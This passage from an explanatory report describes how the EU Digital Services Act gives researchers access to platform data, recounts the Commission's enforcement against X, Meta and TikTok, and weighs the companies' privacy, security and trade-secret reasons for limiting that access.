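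Facebook apologised and called the omission an error. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had noticed that the figures didn't match a report on popular posts that Facebook had published the month before. Without that second source to compare them with, papers based on the faulty figures would have continued to appear. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to keep collecting data through scraping and browser extensions, even where companies share data willingly.

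### What European law provides

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of this data, so they depend less on a company's goodwill. Its strictest rules apply to services used each month by at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), these services must assess the risks they create, pay for independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators and offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling users. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list, with ChatGPT classed as a search engine.

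Article 40 covers researchers' access. It treats public data and internal data differently:

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Posts and their visible counts of likes, comments and reposts | Records of what users saw, predicted scores, results of A/B tests |
| Who can apply | Researchers free of commercial interests, with or without a university post | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
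| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform is based |

The examples of internal data are things a researcher could request, not things that anyone has obtained. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports on a lecture by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, who explained how such a request works. The process has these steps:

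1. The researchers describe the data they want and the risk they plan to study. They also have to disclose their funding, explain why they can't get the data elsewhere and set out how they will keep the data secure. A study of several platforms needs a separate application for each.
2. They apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The one in their own country can help with the application and give an opinion on it, but the one where the platform is based decides. For most large platforms, this is the Irish regulator.
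3. If the regulator approves the researchers and the project, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. The law accepts two grounds, either that the platform doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must propose other data that would serve the same purpose.
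5. The regulator decides whether to change the request. The researchers then get access under whatever safeguards it has set, and must publish their results free of charge.

The platform therefore can't veto a project to avoid embarrassing results. The regulator can refuse one if the researchers have commercial interests or weak data protection, or if the project doesn't concern a "systemic risk" in the EU. These risks include illegal content, harm to elections and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

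User satisfaction is not on the law's list of risks. A study of whether clicks lead a platform to recommend diet videos to people with eating disorders would very likely qualify, but a study of whether clicks measure how much people enjoyed cookery videos probably would not, even if the answer would be useful. Researchers can sometimes study a signal's validity as part of a listed risk, but the law gives them little help in the ordinary case where a feed is a bit worse than its users would like.

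Researchers also have to guess what data to ask for. The Act requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Bruns reports that these are still superficial. A summary of Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, adds that the law never defines "data", and that companies prefer to take it to mean tidy sets of anonymous totals. Such totals could show how many people clicked on a video but not whether the same people later said they regretted it. Researchers need that comparison to check whether clicks are a valid measure of satisfaction.

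Researchers have asked for the results of platforms' own A/B tests, which randomly assign users on a scale researchers could never afford. But Article 40 only provides access to existing data, so researchers can't use it to make a platform run a new experiment, such as one that gives replies a lower weight.

### The record by December 2026

According to Bruns, regulators had not approved any request for internal data by mid-September 2026, nearly eleven months after the detailed rules took effect. Researchers had therefore not yet obtained predicted scores or test results through this part of the law, which could provide both. The lack of approvals may partly be because regulators were handling these applications for the first time and often returned them for several rounds of changes.

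Requests for public data have progressed further, though many have failed or are still pending. The Commission's decision against X contains the most detailed account. The Act began to apply to X on 28 August 2023. X later told the Commission that researchers could have requested free access by emailing a particular address, but it had not told researchers this. None of the researchers the Commission interviewed knew of any way to get free access.

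An application form appeared on 9 November. Researchers submitted 143 applications by the end of the year, and X approved none of them before 26 January 2024. It told the Commission that three employees reviewed applications alongside other duties. In its preliminary findings, which the decision restates, the European Commission objected to several of X's practices:

- X rejected projects for not being "solely" about systemic risks in the EU, including some that the Commission thought plainly were.
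- It turned down two applicants because they worked outside the EU, although the law has no such rule. Both had already answered X's requests for more information.
- It asked for details of board members and indirect funding, which some researchers feared it was using to map who pays for the field.
- Most rejections used a standard text, sent from an address that nobody monitored.
- Successful applicants got access for six months, whatever the length of their project.

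One successful applicant had deliberately proposed a narrow study that X would find "impossible" to reject. X still asked three times for assurance that the study concerned election misinformation and not misinformation in general. A process like this can distort research even when it ends in approval, because researchers choose questions that the company will accept.

X argued that the Commission had given platforms no clear guidance, that X's reading of the rules was justified and that it had answered applicants quickly. It also said that it did not prohibit eligible researchers from scraping and had legitimate reasons to prevent indiscriminate scraping. The lack of guidance is a fair point about the first months of a new law, but it doesn't explain why X kept a free route secret. The Commission rejected X's defence in December 2025 and fined it €120 million for three breaches of the Act,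 including its failure to give researchers access.

The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the remedy. X promised free access to public data and faster decisions, and agreed to stop using its terms to prohibit eligible researchers from scraping. It has until January 2027 to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit. A board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points. The audit will matter because researchers can learn little from access rules until they apply and see how long an answer takes.

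The cases against Meta and TikTok are less advanced. In October 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings that both companies had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports that burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. The companies can answer these accusations before any final decision.

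Meta settled another part of its case on 30 November 2026 by promising simpler ways to report illegal posts and appeal against removals. *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the findings about researchers remained unresolved. *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission also closed two strands of its investigation that day and continued others, but does not list researcher access in either group. The Commission said in December 2025 that it was still investigating researcher access at TikTok.

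The Commission has begun to challenge the design of recommender systems. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, Sarah K's (2026) review for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes preliminary findings against TikTok, Facebook and Instagram over endless scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. In the same period the Commission fined the shopping site Temu €200 million. In its risk assessment, Temu had relied on general information about online shopping and had not properly examined whether its own recommender promoted illegal products.

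In November 2026 the European Commission told TikTok to change its main feed, saying the feed could expose children and vulnerable people to harmful content. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Regulators can demand internal records that academics have not been able to get, so the Commission may have good evidence. But people outside the dispute can't check either side's claim against records of what users were shown.

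### The companies' reasons

Companies give four main reasons for restricting access. Privacy is the most serious, because a list of everything a person has watched can reveal their illness, pregnancy or sexuality. Data has also been misused. An academic's quiz app collected data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica then obtained. According to Bruns, platforms argued during the drafting of the access rules that researchers couldn't be trusted with sensitive data, although the same companies regularly sell data to customers.

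Companies can sell public posts and still refuse to share viewing histories without being inconsistent, because viewing histories are private. But privacy is a poor reason to restrict public like counts or to charge $42,000 a month for public posts, since payment doesn't protect anyone's privacy. For viewing histories, privacy is a reason to let researchers analyse the data in a secure environment and take away only their results.

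Companies have also cited privacy to block research that people had agreed to. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected the political advertisements that volunteers saw. Facebook said it was protecting people's privacy in line with its agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission. An agency official replied that the agreement didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook was reasonably worried about people who appeared in the data without consenting, but advertisers who pay to show political messages to strangers have a weak claim to privacy.

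Platforms have good security reasons to limit access by unknown programs that request millions of pages, because heavy scraping can slow a service down, and spammers or companies training AI models can use the same methods as academics. These concerns don't justify refusing a university team that has given its name, agreed to a limit on its requests and met a recognised security standard.

Trade secrets are a stronger objection to sharing predicted scores than to sharing weights, because a competitor with enough of a model's predictions could inexpensively train another model to imitate it. The general design is largely public, since the large platforms have described similar systems, and X published its weights without obvious serious commercial harm. Researchers also rarely need the model itself. To check whether predicted replies match what people say they want, they need the scores for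 a sample of posts and the survey answers about those posts, under an agreement not to pass them on.

Companies also warn that people will exploit whatever they learn about ranking, and some evidence supports them. Within weeks of X's August 2026 release, Hutchinson was explaining the weights to readers as a guide to posting strategy. But publishers and political parties adapted to Facebook's 2018 formula without having its code, by watching which of their posts did well, so secrecy delays adaptation but does not stop it. The risk is also much lower when a company shows its formula in confidence to a few researchers than when it publishes the formula for everyone. The researchers could publish their findings after the company had changed the weights.

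Disclosure may also discourage companies from doing research. If any internal survey could reach a regulator or a newspaper, managers have a reason not to ask users whether a new feed makes them unhappy. Rules that require companies to hand over only the research they already have would give managers more reason to avoid such questions. Requiring companies to collect certain measures, such as answers from a random sample of users, would reduce this problem.

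An independent organisation could reduce several of these problems by holding the data and checking researchers' results before release. Companies would then not choose who studies them, and universities would not have to store millions of viewing histories. Boutopoulou proposes such an intermediary for Britain, where a 2025 law already lets the government create a system for giving online safety researchers access to data. The intermediary would take years to build, so her taskforce wants clearer rules for scraping and data donation in the meantime.

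In the United States, senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require large platforms to share data with approved researchers, but it has not become law. American academics can apply for data under the European rules, but only for research on risks to people in the EU. Applicants don't have to be based there.
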